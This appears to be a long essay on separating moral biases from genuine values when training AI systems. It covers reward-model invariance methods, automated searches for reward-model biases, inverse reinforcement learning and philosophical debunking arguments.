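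For one reward model, 48.4% of the trained explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's. Some proposals may have failed because the language model making the edits changed something else.

He and colleagues used the explanations to find six suspicious influences on a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, including padding, polished language and repeating the user's details back to them. They added these features to rejected answers, kept the original labels, and trained the reward model further. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such features, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. However, training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement came from additional training rather than from targeting the six influences.

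### The named victim

With moral labels, researchers have mostly used related ideas to build datasets and tests. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* includes pairs of similar scenarios that people label differently, so that a model can't succeed by recognising a few suspicious words. One small model gave a 97% probability that it was wrong to convert human bodies into atoms for paperclips, but 59% when the speaker said he had been asked to make as many paperclips as possible and had complied. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, a model whose developers added 1.2 million examples to its training data, many of which changed the context of an action or the intention behind it. Both datasets train models to respond to differences that matter, as the better and worse answers in Crome do.

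*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) tests whether models ignore people's social and demographic identities, which shouldn't matter, when judging their human rights. It counts how often a model fails to affirm a right across 8,094 statements. All the models made fewer errors when the statements were about rights that people *should* have. A model that denies that poor people have the right to own property may be making a factual claim about how governments treat them rather than showing a moral bias.

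Suppose a developer wants to train a model on biased moral ratings and remove the bias. People rate the wrongness of an act, on a scale from 0 to 10, as 8 when the description names the victim and 4 when it doesn't, although the cases are otherwise the same. The developer decides that the name is irrelevant and requires the model to give both versions the same rating.

The model could give 8 to both, 6 to both or 4 to both. All of these are perfectly invariant, so the requirement doesn't help to choose between them. The training data decide instead. If a share *p* of the ratings are for named victims, and the model minimises the average squared error, it will give both versions a rating of

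8*p* + 4(1 − *p*).

With equal numbers of named and unnamed cases, this is 6. With three named cases for every unnamed one, it is 7.

| Rating for both versions | Average squared error, equal numbers | Average squared error, three named to one unnamed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 |

The share of stories that name the victim may depend only on where the developer got them, and it has no bearing on how wrong the act is. Newspapers usually name victims and government statistics don't, so a model trained on ratings of newspaper stories would judge the same act more harshly than one trained on ratings of cases from government statistics.

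The mix can also change how the model ranks different acts. Suppose raters call this act worse than a particular theft 80% of the time when the act's victim is named, and 40% of the time otherwise. A Bradley–Terry model that has to give both versions the same score will set that score to match the average. With equal numbers of each, the average is 60%, so the model will rank the act as worse than the theft. With one named case for every four unnamed ones, the average is 48%, so the model will rank the theft as worse.

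Veitch and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the best invariant model for one mix of data is also the best for another. One condition is that the attribute is correlated with whatever determines the labels but doesn't affect them itself. Length can meet this condition if raters care only about accuracy and accurate answers happen to be long. The victim's name violates it because adding the name changes the ratings. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to errors in the raters' own judgments, which matter most here.

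To choose a level, the developer needs a further reason to trust one of the ratings. The 8 may be closer to the truth if people who read about unnamed victims barely think about the harm, while the 4 may be closer if a name makes people exaggerate it. Asking raters to consider both versions together and agree on one rating would at least keep the level from depending on the mix of versions in the data, though the agreed rating might still be wrong.

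### Who decides what is irrelevant?

Each of these methods gets its standard of relevance from somewhere:

| Method | What sets the standard |
|---|---|
| Penalty for differences between bins (*Beyond Reward Hacking*) | The developer names the attribute to ignore |
| Crome | A language model lists the attributes that matter |
| DynaCF | The developer writes rules for changes that shouldn't affect the score |
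| CausalRM | The labels; whatever predicts them counts as relevant |
| RewardExplainer | A language model picks out influences unrelated to quality |

The developer's list of irrelevant influences is usually short, and it will omit any that nobody thought of. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, adjusts individual neurons to reduce five types of bias that its authors chose in advance.

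Crome needs no knowledge of irrelevant attributes, as Srivastava and colleagues say, but only because it has a list of relevant ones and treats everything else as irrelevant. The two lists may be equally easy to write for chat answers, but for moral judgments a list of irrelevant attributes is easier. Most people can agree that the typeface of a story doesn't matter. Anyone writing a complete list of what does matter would have to decide whether to include consent, intention and family ties, which is much of what moral philosophers disagree about. A learner that starts with few moral beliefs would do better with a short list of irrelevant attributes, even if the list is incomplete.

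Even a short list of influences to ignore can contain disputed items. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tests whether models' verdicts change with people's demographic attributes, including race, religion, age and criminal history. Someone could reasonably think a criminal record matters when deciding whether to trust a person with a child.

Several researchers have tried to discover the list automatically. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, ask a language model to look at answers and their scores and propose features that the reward model might favour. Other language models then add each feature to some answers and remove it from others. For a feature A, the researchers measure

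- *R*(A), the average amount by which adding the feature raises the reward model's score, and
- *J*(A), how often a separate language model, acting as a judge, prefers the answer with the feature.

They count A as a possible bias if *R*(A) is above 0 and *J*(A) is below 0.5, meaning the reward model favours the feature but the judge doesn't. They keep the most promising features, ask a language model for variations on them, and repeat the process.

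The search found biases that few people would have thought to look for. Skywork-V2-8B, then the top reward model on RewardBench 2, often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. A single typing error in one sampled answer had led the search to try doubled words and then extra spaces. Adding invented details about events that never happened also raised an answer's score by 2.5 points on average, although the judge preferred the answers with these details only 16% of the time.

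Wang and colleagues tested 17 candidates on new data and confirmed 10. The search found which features influence the reward model, but the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified them as undesirable, and the researchers then removed any that people wouldn't consider undesirable. That classification is uncontroversial for triple spaces. But the 17 candidates also included suggesting professional help to a user distressed about a conspiracy theory, and telling someone who asks for help with unethical behaviour how to report it. Whether a reward model should favour such advice depends on what one considers a good answer.

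RewardExplainer's list raises the same question. One of its six suspicious influences is stating uncertainty in numbers, which can make an answer seem more careful than it is but improves the answer if the numbers are right. A reward model that learned to ignore these numbers would lose a good reason to prefer one answer to another.

Other methods reduce the need to name attributes but still require a standard for what counts as an error. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a reward model to search for its own failures without a hand-prepared list of attributes. The method still needs a criterion for which scores count as failures. At OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, turn a reward model into a set of readable scoring rules. People can read a rule and object to it, but only if they know what is wrong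 with it.

One could instead look for influences in human judgments themselves. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) uses people's ratings to learn which contexts change their view of acts such as killing, deceiving and breaking the law. This method could reveal that a victim's name affects people's ratings, even if nobody had suspected it. But it would also reveal that self-defence affects them, and nothing in the ratings distinguishes the influence a model should ignore from the one it should keep.

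A language model acting as a judge could make this distinction in obvious cases, but would be less reliable for errors it shares with the raters. If the judge also favoured identified victims, as some models do, both it and a reward model trained on human ratings would prefer the harsher verdict when the victim has a name. Wang and colleagues' search would not report a bias, because the two models would agree.

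## Telling a mistake from a value when only behaviour is observed

A person's behaviour depends on both what she values and how she turns her values into choices, but an observer sees only the behaviour. This makes it difficult to learn from behaviour alone that a victim's name is irrelevant. If a donor gives more to a named child, the extra generosity might be a slip or might reflect her values, and the rest of her behaviour may not reveal which, because it has the same two causes.

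### Four explanations of one donor

Suppose a donor always gives $20 when an appeal names a hungry child and $10 when it doesn't. (Experiments disagree about whether real donors favour identified victims this much, or at all.) Suppose also that

gift = concern × distortion,

where concern is what she would give if she acted perfectly on her values. At least four explanations fit her gifts:

| Explanation | Concern (named, unnamed) | Distortion (named, unnamed) |
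|---|---|---|
| She cares equally about both, but names carry her away | 10, 10 | 2, 1 |
| She cares twice as much about named children | 20, 10 | 1, 1 |
| She cares more about unnamed children, but names carry her away even more strongly | 5, 10 | 4, 1 |
| She wants the children to go hungry, and always does the opposite of what she wants | −20, −10 | −1, −1 |

All four explanations predict the same gift to every child, so watching her give to another thousand children would not show which is true. But an AI model that managed her donations would need to know. To act on her values, it should split the money equally in the first case, favour named children in the second, favour unnamed children in the third and give nothing in the fourth.

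Computer scientists call the task of inferring goals from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Economists have a similar method, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) points out that both fields assume people choose rationally, apart from some apparent randomness. Methods that make this assumption can work well. Google Maps used 110 million trips to infer which routes travellers prefer, and its recommendations improved by 16% to 24%. But assuming that the donor is rational means choosing the second explanation before looking at the evidence.

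### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person with three objects:

- A policy, π, specifies what she does in every situation.
- A reward function, *R*, specifies how much she values each action in each situation.
- A planner, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all her biases as well as her rationality.

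A learner that knows π has to find a planner and a reward function for which

*p*(*R*) = π.

Every possible reward function belongs to some pair that satisfies this equation, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. So even someone who knew what the donor would do in every possible situation could not rule out any set of values.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and show that this favours some absurd pairs:

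- The planner always produces π, and the person values nothing.
- The planner picks whatever has the highest immediate reward, and the person values doing exactly what she does.
- The planner picks whatever has the lowest immediate reward, and the person disvalues doing exactly what she does.

Any pair that fits her behaviour is enough to reproduce π, so it can't be much simpler than π. Each of these three needs only a few lines of code beyond π, so they are all close to the minimum. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function hardly changes the length of the program, so simplicity can't rule out that the donor wants children to go hungry.

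Armstrong and Mindermann think that a reasonable pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how strong each bias is. It also has to settle what counts as rational, and people's opinions about this vary between cultures and even change in response to argument. This part of the argument is a conjecture. One could object that the shortest program for reproducing human behaviour may already compute what people want and how they plan, since brains presumably do something similar, so the reasonable pair might be as simple as any other. Small differences in length could also matter, since the usual simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for each additional bit, so a theory ten bits longer is about 1,000 times less likely. But this objection does little to solve the problem of reversed signs, because a program that minimises something need not be longer than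 one that maximises it.

The learner therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they think people already share some of them, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

### Assuming particular biases

One approach is to write a known bias into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue whatever is available soon. In its model, a person divides the value of a reward that is *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* is the strength of the bias. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow (discounted values of 100 and 55). She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in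 30 (3.44 and 3.23), but when the thirtieth day comes she will prefer the $100.

Evans and colleagues applied the model to an imaginary person who walks around a small map looking for lunch. On three trips, the person ends up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model without the bias infers that the person prefers doughnuts. The model with the bias gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, because one doughnut trip looked like giving in to temptation and the café trip took a detour that avoided it. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, which is compatible with an even split given the margin of error of 7 points. Because the person was imaginary, there was no real preference to check these answers against. The experiment could show only that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, and Evans and colleagues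 say that the field needs a better standard.

The model also assumes that the person's real preference is the one she has before discounting. Someone else might say that she prefers the café from a distance and doughnuts up close, and that neither preference is a mistake. Similarly, a researcher who wrote "names double her gifts" into a model of the donor would infer equal concern because he had assumed it.

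If the assumption is right, a bias can even make values easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person would move away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards was larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer can tell from her path which one it is. But in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) stress that no model of human behaviour will be completely accurate. They therefore worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate without leading to wrong conclusions about what someone values.

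Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply the idea to preference labels. They ask a language model for the probability, *D*, that bias influenced a label, and then calculate

β = σ(*k*(θ − *D*)),

where σ is the function that turns scores into probabilities in a Bradley–Terry model, θ is a threshold and *k* here sets how sharply β changes around it. They multiply the difference between two answers' scores by β. If *k* is 10, θ is 0.5 and one answer leads by 2 points, the reward model expects people to choose that answer 88% of the time when *D* is 0.1, but only 51% of the time when *D* is 0.9. In the second case the label is almost a coin toss, so the reward model learns little from it.

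Horter and colleagues trained models on data in which biased answers beat correct ones three times out of four, and their method made the models more likely to choose the correct answers. However, the data came from tests of biases such as the gambler's fallacy, and these tests specify which answer counts as unbiased. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases for which the detector's output was backwards, and reversed the output for those biases. To use this method on the donor, someone would have to supply examples in which equal gifts counted as correct.

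### Learning biases from known goals

An algorithm could try to learn people's biases from their behaviour in tasks where their goals are known. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated agents that moved around a grid containing seven squares with rewards or penalties. Some agents were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and half of them also chose somewhat randomly. A neural network learned an agent's way of planning from 7,000 grids with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others.

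The researchers measured what share of the maximum reward someone could collect by acting on the inferred values. This share averaged 89.5% over 12 types of agent, compared with 79.7% for a network that assumed noisy rationality and 67.0% for one that assumed perfect rationality. Another version, which had no known rewards but started by assuming that the agent was close to rational and then adjusted, reached 86.4%. Without that starting assumption it reached only 2.6%, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

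Shah and colleagues were disappointed because the neural network planned inexactly. For an agent that planned perfectly, a program that planned exactly achieved 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network that learned from known rewards. The program also beat the network on all five types of agent that were biased but didn't choose randomly, although it didn't account for their biases. It did worse with agents that chose somewhat randomly. When such an agent was otherwise perfect, the program achieved only 8.7%, while the network achieved 91.4%.

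Both versions assume that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. A researcher could apply this to the donor by paying her to divide a fund so that it feeds as many children as possible. If she still gives named children 1.5 times as much, names distort her choices. If they distort her own giving by the same factor, her concern for a named child is 20 / 1.5 ≈ $13, compared with $10 for an unnamed one, so she has both a bias and unequal concern. But names might affect her less when she is trying to meet a target than when an appeal moves her, and the researcher would then mistake some of her bias for concern.

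People's methods may also change as they gain experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the goals of someone who is still learning how to achieve them. They prove that some algorithms succeed under certain assumptions about how that person learns, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

### Intervening instead of watching

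*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that additional passive observation can't solve the problem. Suppose two possible donors would produce the same records, but one wants an equal split and the other doesn't. If a learner recommends an equal split with probability *q* after seeing these records, it is right with probability *q* about the first donor and at most 1 − *q* about the second. However many records the learner has, its chance of being right is therefore no higher than 50% for at least one of the donors.

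Intervening can help in some cases. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider someone who chooses repeatedly between slot machines and learns from the results. If a machine pays out half the time, and she mistakes a fifth of her losses for wins, she will think it pays out 60% of the time. She then behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose machine really does pay out 60% of the time. An observer who sees only their choices can't tell them apart. (One who also saw the payouts might.)

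If the observer forces a machine to lose many times in a row, an unbiased person gives up on it. Someone with a strong confirmation bias, who overlooks losses on a machine she already trusts, keeps playing. Biechy and colleagues prove that if she trusts the machine enough at the start, a finite number of forced losses will distinguish her from the unbiased person with any required accuracy. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on prior beliefs. For example, someone who overlooks some wins but no losses will respond to forced losses just as an unbiased person would.

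The proof also assumes that both people want only the winnings. Someone who liked the machine would keep playing too. If the donor kept giving to named children after a researcher told her that her gifts were not arriving, she might be ignoring the evidence or might value the gesture.

### Asking people which influences they disown

A researcher can also let people judge their own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, count a choice as a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person would not stand by it after understanding the conflict. They first asked participants whether they wanted their choices made according to certain rules, including transitivity. Participants accepted these rules about 85% of the time, but accepted versions that required the opposite choice only about 10% of the time. The participants then chose between lotteries and often broke the rules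 they had accepted.

When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out these conflicts, people changed their choices in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. In just over a third, they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it. The method therefore identifies many mistakes but leaves a large share of the conflicts unexplained.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data for each rule separately. They found good evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules: transitivity, and the rule that adding an option you don't choose shouldn't change which of the others you prefer. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people have trouble recognising violations of the more complicated rules. If so, a person's refusal to revise a choice is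 weak evidence that she meant it.

A researcher could use the same procedure with the donor, asking whether a child's name should affect her gifts, showing her what she gave, and letting her change either her answer or her gifts. If she maintains that the name should not matter and changes her gifts, this supports the first explanation in the table, although she might still care more about some children than others and be embarrassed to admit it.

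Asking her *why* she gave more would be less useful. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites research showing that people have limited access to the causes of their judgments and can even explain choices they didn't make. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people named urgency as the main reason they wanted help with an email, but urgency did not predict when they wanted it. A learner should therefore use experiments to find out what influences a person, and ask her only whether she approves of that influence.

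Her approval is also behaviour, produced by a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense just as her other actions are, so it helps only if the learner assumes that what she says usually expresses her values. The learner must also decide when to ask her and what to tell her first. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which proposes judging an AI model partly by whether people later endorse how their preferences have changed, acknowledges that such decisions involve substantive normative commitments.

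She may also have no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up answers on the spot without holding any real opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from preference data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The learner would be wrong to classify answers made up on the spot as either values or biases.

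### From preferences to moral facts

The donor may really care twice as much about named children. Her gifts would then not be mistaken by her own standards, but she could still be wrong about what the children are owed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* uses kidney allocation as a test case for AI that helps people avoid moral errors caused by ignorance, confusion and bias. If the people who allocate kidneys care more about some patients for no good reason, a model that inferred their values perfectly would repeat the error.

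A learner looking for moral facts faces a problem with the same structure. The moral facts correspond to the reward function, and whatever process leads from them to human judgments corresponds to the planner. For any set of moral facts, some pattern of human error would produce exactly the judgments that people make. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

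Moral realists can use disagreement to detect error in a way that people who study preferences cannot. Two donors can have different values without either being mistaken, but if there is one set of moral facts and the donors contradict each other about what a child is owed, at least one of them is wrong. This method would miss an error that everyone shares.

A realist can also use evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns what a learner can infer from a person's policy, but doctors can measure how hunger affects children. Suppose they find that hunger harms named and unnamed children equally. This rules out the suggestion that the named children needed more help, but not the view that being identified gives a child a stronger claim to help. To rule that out, the realist needs a premise such as "equal harms give people equal claims to help". Together, this premise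 and the medical evidence imply that it is a mistake to think the named child has a stronger claim when nothing else distinguishes the children.

Cornell realists could offer a more general premise, that "wrong" refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of the word. But if both a victim's suffering and her name affect how people use the word, the learner has to decide whether the name is part of what "wrong" refers to or a source of error. More data about how people use the word would not settle this, and a critic could ask whether the learner was relying on the judgments it was supposed to check.

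## Whether the diagnoses presuppose the moral knowledge they are meant to supply

A learner that discounts a judgment because a victim's name influenced it has to believe that names don't matter morally. That belief is also a moral judgment, so a critic can ask where it came from and whether its source is any better. Regina Rini argues that anyone who tries to discredit moral judgments by citing their causes will face this question again after every answer.

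### Rini's regress

Yeo explains Rini's argument using the Loop experiment, in which people's verdicts depended on which trolley case they had just read. The argument against these verdicts has an empirical premise, that the order of the cases influences people's verdicts for reasons other than learning. It also has a theoretical premise, that a process influenced in this way doesn't track the moral truth.

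Rini asks what supports the theoretical premise. She compares the critic to someone testing whether a cat can recognise spiders. The tester might put spiders at different heights or camouflage them, and see whether the cat pounces on them but ignores balls of dust. The tester has to know which objects are spiders to score the test. Rini thinks people similarly accept that order is irrelevant only because they have thought about particular acts. They are unwilling to say, for example, that an act is wrong when they read about it first but permissible when they read about it second.

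The regress then runs as follows:

1. A critic relies on some moral judgments to discredit others, such as the verdicts on Loop.
2. If the supporting judgments resemble the discredited ones, she has reason to doubt them too, just as someone who learns that some of her perceptions are unreliable should worry about similar ones.
3. To remove the doubt, she has to show that the supporting judgments came from a process that does track the moral truth.
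4. To show this, she needs further moral judgments. If these also resemble the discredited ones, she is back at step 2.

Rini says that unless this ends somewhere, the critic never has suitable grounds for her conclusion. Rini thinks the problem affects Liao and colleagues' argument about Loop and Greene's argument against deontological judgments, among others.

### Finding a fault without knowing the answer

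Yeo replies that people can know that order is morally irrelevant without working it out from particular acts. They may simply see this when they think about what morality is, or infer it from supervenience.

Rini anticipates this reply and says it is conceptually possible for moral truth to depend on order, because the truth of some other statements seems to. For example, it sounds fine to say "If Ann had come to the party, she would have enjoyed it", and then "If Ann and her ex-husband had both come, she would have been miserable". In the opposite order, the statement that Ann would have enjoyed the party no longer sounds true. Yeo answers that philosophers disagree about whether order affects the truth of such statements or only whether they are appropriate to say. In subjects more like ethics, such as prudence or chess, it is hard to imagine that the best move depends on the order in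 which someone hears the options.

People also don't treat the claim that order is irrelevant like an ordinary moral generalisation. Someone who thinks that only pleasure is valuable may become less confident after considering Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people a lifetime of pleasant illusions. But when she finds that a verdict has changed with the order of the cases, she concludes that something is wrong with the verdict rather than wondering whether order matters after all.

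Yeo then changes the test of the cat. Suppose there are two boxes, one red and one green, and one contains a spider while the other contains a ball of dust. The tester can't see inside them, but she knows that the contents never move. The cat can see inside, and always pounces when it thinks it sees a spider. Over many trials, it pounces on the red box half the time and on the green box the other half. Whichever box contains the spider, the cat has been right only half the time. The tester can therefore tell that the cat is unreliable without knowing which box contains the spider.

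She does have to assume that the spider and the dust don't swap places, just as the critic has to assume that the moral truth about a case doesn't change with the order of presentation. Yeo notes that very young infants seem to expect objects to persist, so people may not have to learn this assumption by identifying particular objects.

A test of this kind can't establish much. A cat that always pounced on the red box would pass, even if the red box contained the dust. When a cat fails, the tester still doesn't know where the spider is. So Rini is wrong if she means that nobody can detect an unreliable process without making particular moral judgments, but she is right that showing a process is reliable requires them.

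### Doubts about the supporting judgments

A critic who does rely on particular moral judgments may still avoid the regress, because step 2 applies only if those judgments resemble the ones she is attacking. She could support the claim that order is irrelevant with a judgment about promises. Keeping a promise depends on an earlier commitment and need not involve bodily harm, so a judgment about it has little in common with a verdict on Loop. Rini replies that Liao and colleagues' argument threatens so many judgments that the supporting ones are likely to resemble some of them. Yeo thinks the number of threatened judgments is a poor measure of resemblance, since a thousand verdicts on trolleys may all be alike and all be quite different from a verdict on a promise.

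The critic can also test the supporting judgments for the same fault. Wiegmann and colleagues found that the order of the cases did not change verdicts on pushing a man off a bridge, so Yeo suggests using those verdicts as support. Schwitzgebel and Cushman later found a small change. The test is somewhat circular, because passing it counts in favour of a judgment only if order is irrelevant, which is the claim the judgment is supposed to support. But it still has some value, because the judgments could have failed it.

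Rini could demand proof that the supporting judgments have no faults. Yeo considers this unreasonable because nobody can meet that standard in any subject, and a sceptic could make the same demand without any experiments. The standard would also apply to people who trust their verdicts on Loop, so it would not protect those verdicts from the critic.

Vavova raises a similar dilemma for the claim that evolution has made people's moral beliefs unreliable. If people may not assume any moral claims, they can't tell that evolution has misled them, because that would require assuming that what is right differs from what helps people reproduce. If they may assume some, such as that pain is bad and survival is good, they can use these to correct the others. She points out that her argument removes a reason to think moral beliefs are mistaken, but does not show that they are correct.

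Yeo also argues that debunking can work even if there is a regress. Suppose doubts about the verdicts on Loop do spread to the supporting judgments. Yeo uses three numbers between 0 and 1:

- D is how strongly the theoretical premise undermines the verdicts on Loop.
- S is how strongly doubts about those verdicts spread to the supporting judgments, because the two are similar.
- B is how strongly the supporting judgments support the theoretical premise.

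If the critic finds a new reason that increases her justification for the theoretical premise by 0.1, the resulting doubts reduce this gain to

0.1 − 0.1·D·S·B.

If D is 0.5, S is 0.7 and B is 1, the gain falls from 0.1 to 0.1 − 0.035 = 0.065, or about two-thirds of its original size. It falls to zero only if D, S and B are all 1.

This calculation follows the doubts around the circle once. But as the premise loses support, it undermines the verdicts on Loop less, which removes some of the doubts. If the three relations hold in both directions, the only gain consistent with all of them is 0.1 / (1 + D·S·B), or about 0.074 in the example. Even if D, S and B are all 1, half the original gain remains.

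Rini could object that the supporting judgments have no justification at all until someone confirms them, so there is no gain to reduce. Yeo replies that optometrists use their own eyes to check other people's, and anyone who checked the optometrists would have to do the same, but nobody concludes that eye tests are worthless. The critic can also be the person whose judgments are under attack. Someone who believes that order is irrelevant and also trusts her verdict on Loop has conflicting beliefs, whether or not there is a regress. Yeo tentatively suggests that debunking succeeds when she has enough justification for the supporting judgments, and more than she has for the ones under attack.

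This is a good answer for people because they already have moral beliefs. A learner that starts with none has no conflicts between beliefs to resolve and no belief it is entitled to trust over another. It has to get its moral premises from the people it learns from.

### If principles already outrank cases

The philosopher Peter Königs worries instead that debunking may be unnecessary. *Quick Objections to Greene's Argument*, from the same lecture notes as *Cognitive Miracles*, quotes his claim that debunking arguments are "dialectically useless" if judgments about cases are always subordinate to more general ones. A relevance premise, such as the claim that personal force doesn't matter, is a general judgment. If it automatically outranks people's verdicts on the pole and the trapdoor, they should already treat the two cases alike, whatever caused their verdicts.

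The lecture notes reply that philosophers often use cases to challenge principles instead. Thomson and Kamm do this, but that doesn't answer someone who thinks they are wrong to do so.

A better reply is that a premise about whether a factor is morally relevant rarely settles a case by itself. Someone can be certain that force is irrelevant but suspect that the pole and trapdoor cases differ in some other important way, until an experiment shows that only force explains her different verdicts. A learner who starts with only a short list of irrelevant factors therefore needs the experiment. Königs's objection does succeed against people whose principles already decide every case. A convinced utilitarian, for example, can conclude that the two cases are morally the same without an experiment.

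Still, the objection shows that the value of debunking depends on how much weight a judgment about a case would otherwise have. If the judgment has almost none, discrediting it gains little. If the judgment is much more plausible than the relevance premise, the critic should give up the premise. Debunking is most useful when the judgment and the premise are about equally plausible.

### What each premise can show

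The diagnoses need moral premises of very different strengths:

| Premise the critic needs | Example | The most that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Logic: an act cannot be both wrong and permissible | The woman's five claims about factory farming and bullfighting | At least one of the claims is false |
| Supervenience, provided that the presentation is not part of the case | Different verdicts on Loop after Footbridge and after Switch | The verdicts should match |
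| A moral premise that almost everyone shares | Race by itself has no bearing on guilt | A belief in someone's guilt that rests mainly on his race is unsupported |
| A disputed moral premise | Force and distance do not matter, or the number of victims does | Certain judgments are unsupported or should change, if the premise is true |

Some familiar tests for error assume slightly more than they seem to. Someone who condemns an act on Monday and approves of it a week later doesn't contradict herself at either time. To conclude that she was wrong at least once, the critic must assume that the moral truth about the act did not change during the week. This assumption is very safe, but it doesn't follow from logic alone.

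Showing that a particular act is wrong takes stronger premises than logic and supervenience. If a man permitted every act you condemn and condemned every act you permit, a critic who used only those two premises would find conflicts in exactly the same places in his verdicts as in yours, so the premises fit his morality as well as they fit yours. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem in inferring values from behaviour.

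Adding claims about irrelevance doesn't help. The man can agree that race, names and distance make no difference, apply this consistently, and still be wrong about every act. So a developer who knows only that a victim's name is irrelevant can't tell whether to rate the act at 4, 6 or 8. To say that a verdict is false, a critic needs a premise about which acts are right or wrong, such as the factory case's premise about killing an innocent person.

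A learner can be partly confident in a disputed premise, rather than accepting or ignoring it. If it is 80% confident that force is morally irrelevant, and two cases differ only in force, it can be at least 80% confident that anyone who judges them differently is wrong about one of them. But it still needs a basis for its initial 80% confidence.

### Factors that people reject once they notice them

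The most direct source is what people say about the influences on their own verdicts. In *The Philosopher in the Theater*, Cushman and Greene cite a 2006 study by Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser in which people's verdicts depended on physical force. When people recognised this, they often rejected force as morally irrelevant. One participant had been less critical of someone who killed by pulling a line than of someone who pushed a man. The participant felt "fooled" because pulling the line seemed more passive, and said "that view is hard to justify now".

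A learner could collect relevance premises by recording which influences people reject in this way. This might separate force from factors such as intention, which people often cite as reasons for their verdicts.

The method risks circularity, because rejecting a factor is itself a moral judgment. It isn't simply circular, since people's opinions about factors can conflict with their verdicts on cases, as they do here. But the learner needs a reason to trust the opinions more than the verdicts, which is the ranking Königs describes. A participant's difficulty in justifying a view also doesn't show that the view is false. The students whom Royzman and colleagues interviewed about Julie and Mark withdrew reasons they still believed, partly because they felt pressured.

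Trusting the factors that people accept is equally risky. Many people think it is worse to cause harm by acting than by failing to act, and the US Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in 1997 when it upheld New York's ban on assisted suicide. People often defend this view by saying that actions cause harm in a way that omissions do not. But Cushman and Greene point out that people make the same distinction when nothing moral is at stake. If John rolls a ball towards some bowling pins, and Jane lets a ball roll towards them, people think John is more responsible for knocking the pins down and intended it more.

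The moral distinction may therefore come from a general habit of thinking about causes. In a brain-imaging study that Cushman and Greene describe, people who condemned harmful omissions more strongly had more activity in an area associated with controlled reasoning. This suggests that people condemn harmful actions automatically but need effort to condemn harmful omissions. If the habit also makes the distinction seem right when people consider it in general terms, asking them about it isn't an independent check. The learner would record the distinction as confirmed because the same habit had influenced both answers.

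A learner can reduce this problem by testing people's opinions about factors the way it tests their verdicts. It could ask people who have not seen the cases, change the wording and order of the questions, and ask again a week later. For this it only has to assume that presentation is irrelevant. This weakens Rini's regress, because a critic can use a very safe premise to look for faults in the source of a less safe one. However, the tests would not reveal an error that everyone makes every time.

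### Formal intuitions

The philosopher Michael Huemer would start with more abstract judgments. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, puts special trust in what he calls formal intuitions, which restrict what a moral theory can say without judging anything to be good or bad. He gives six examples, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. "Better than" is transitive.
2. Two things that match in every non-evaluative respect are morally the same.
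3. If one may do A, and may also do B given that one does A, then one may do both.
4. If it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, then it is wrong to do both.
5. If B results from adding something valuable to A, without creating anything bad or reducing the value of what was already there, then B is better than A.
6. Choosing A and B over A and C has the same moral status as choosing B over C when one knows that A will happen anyway.

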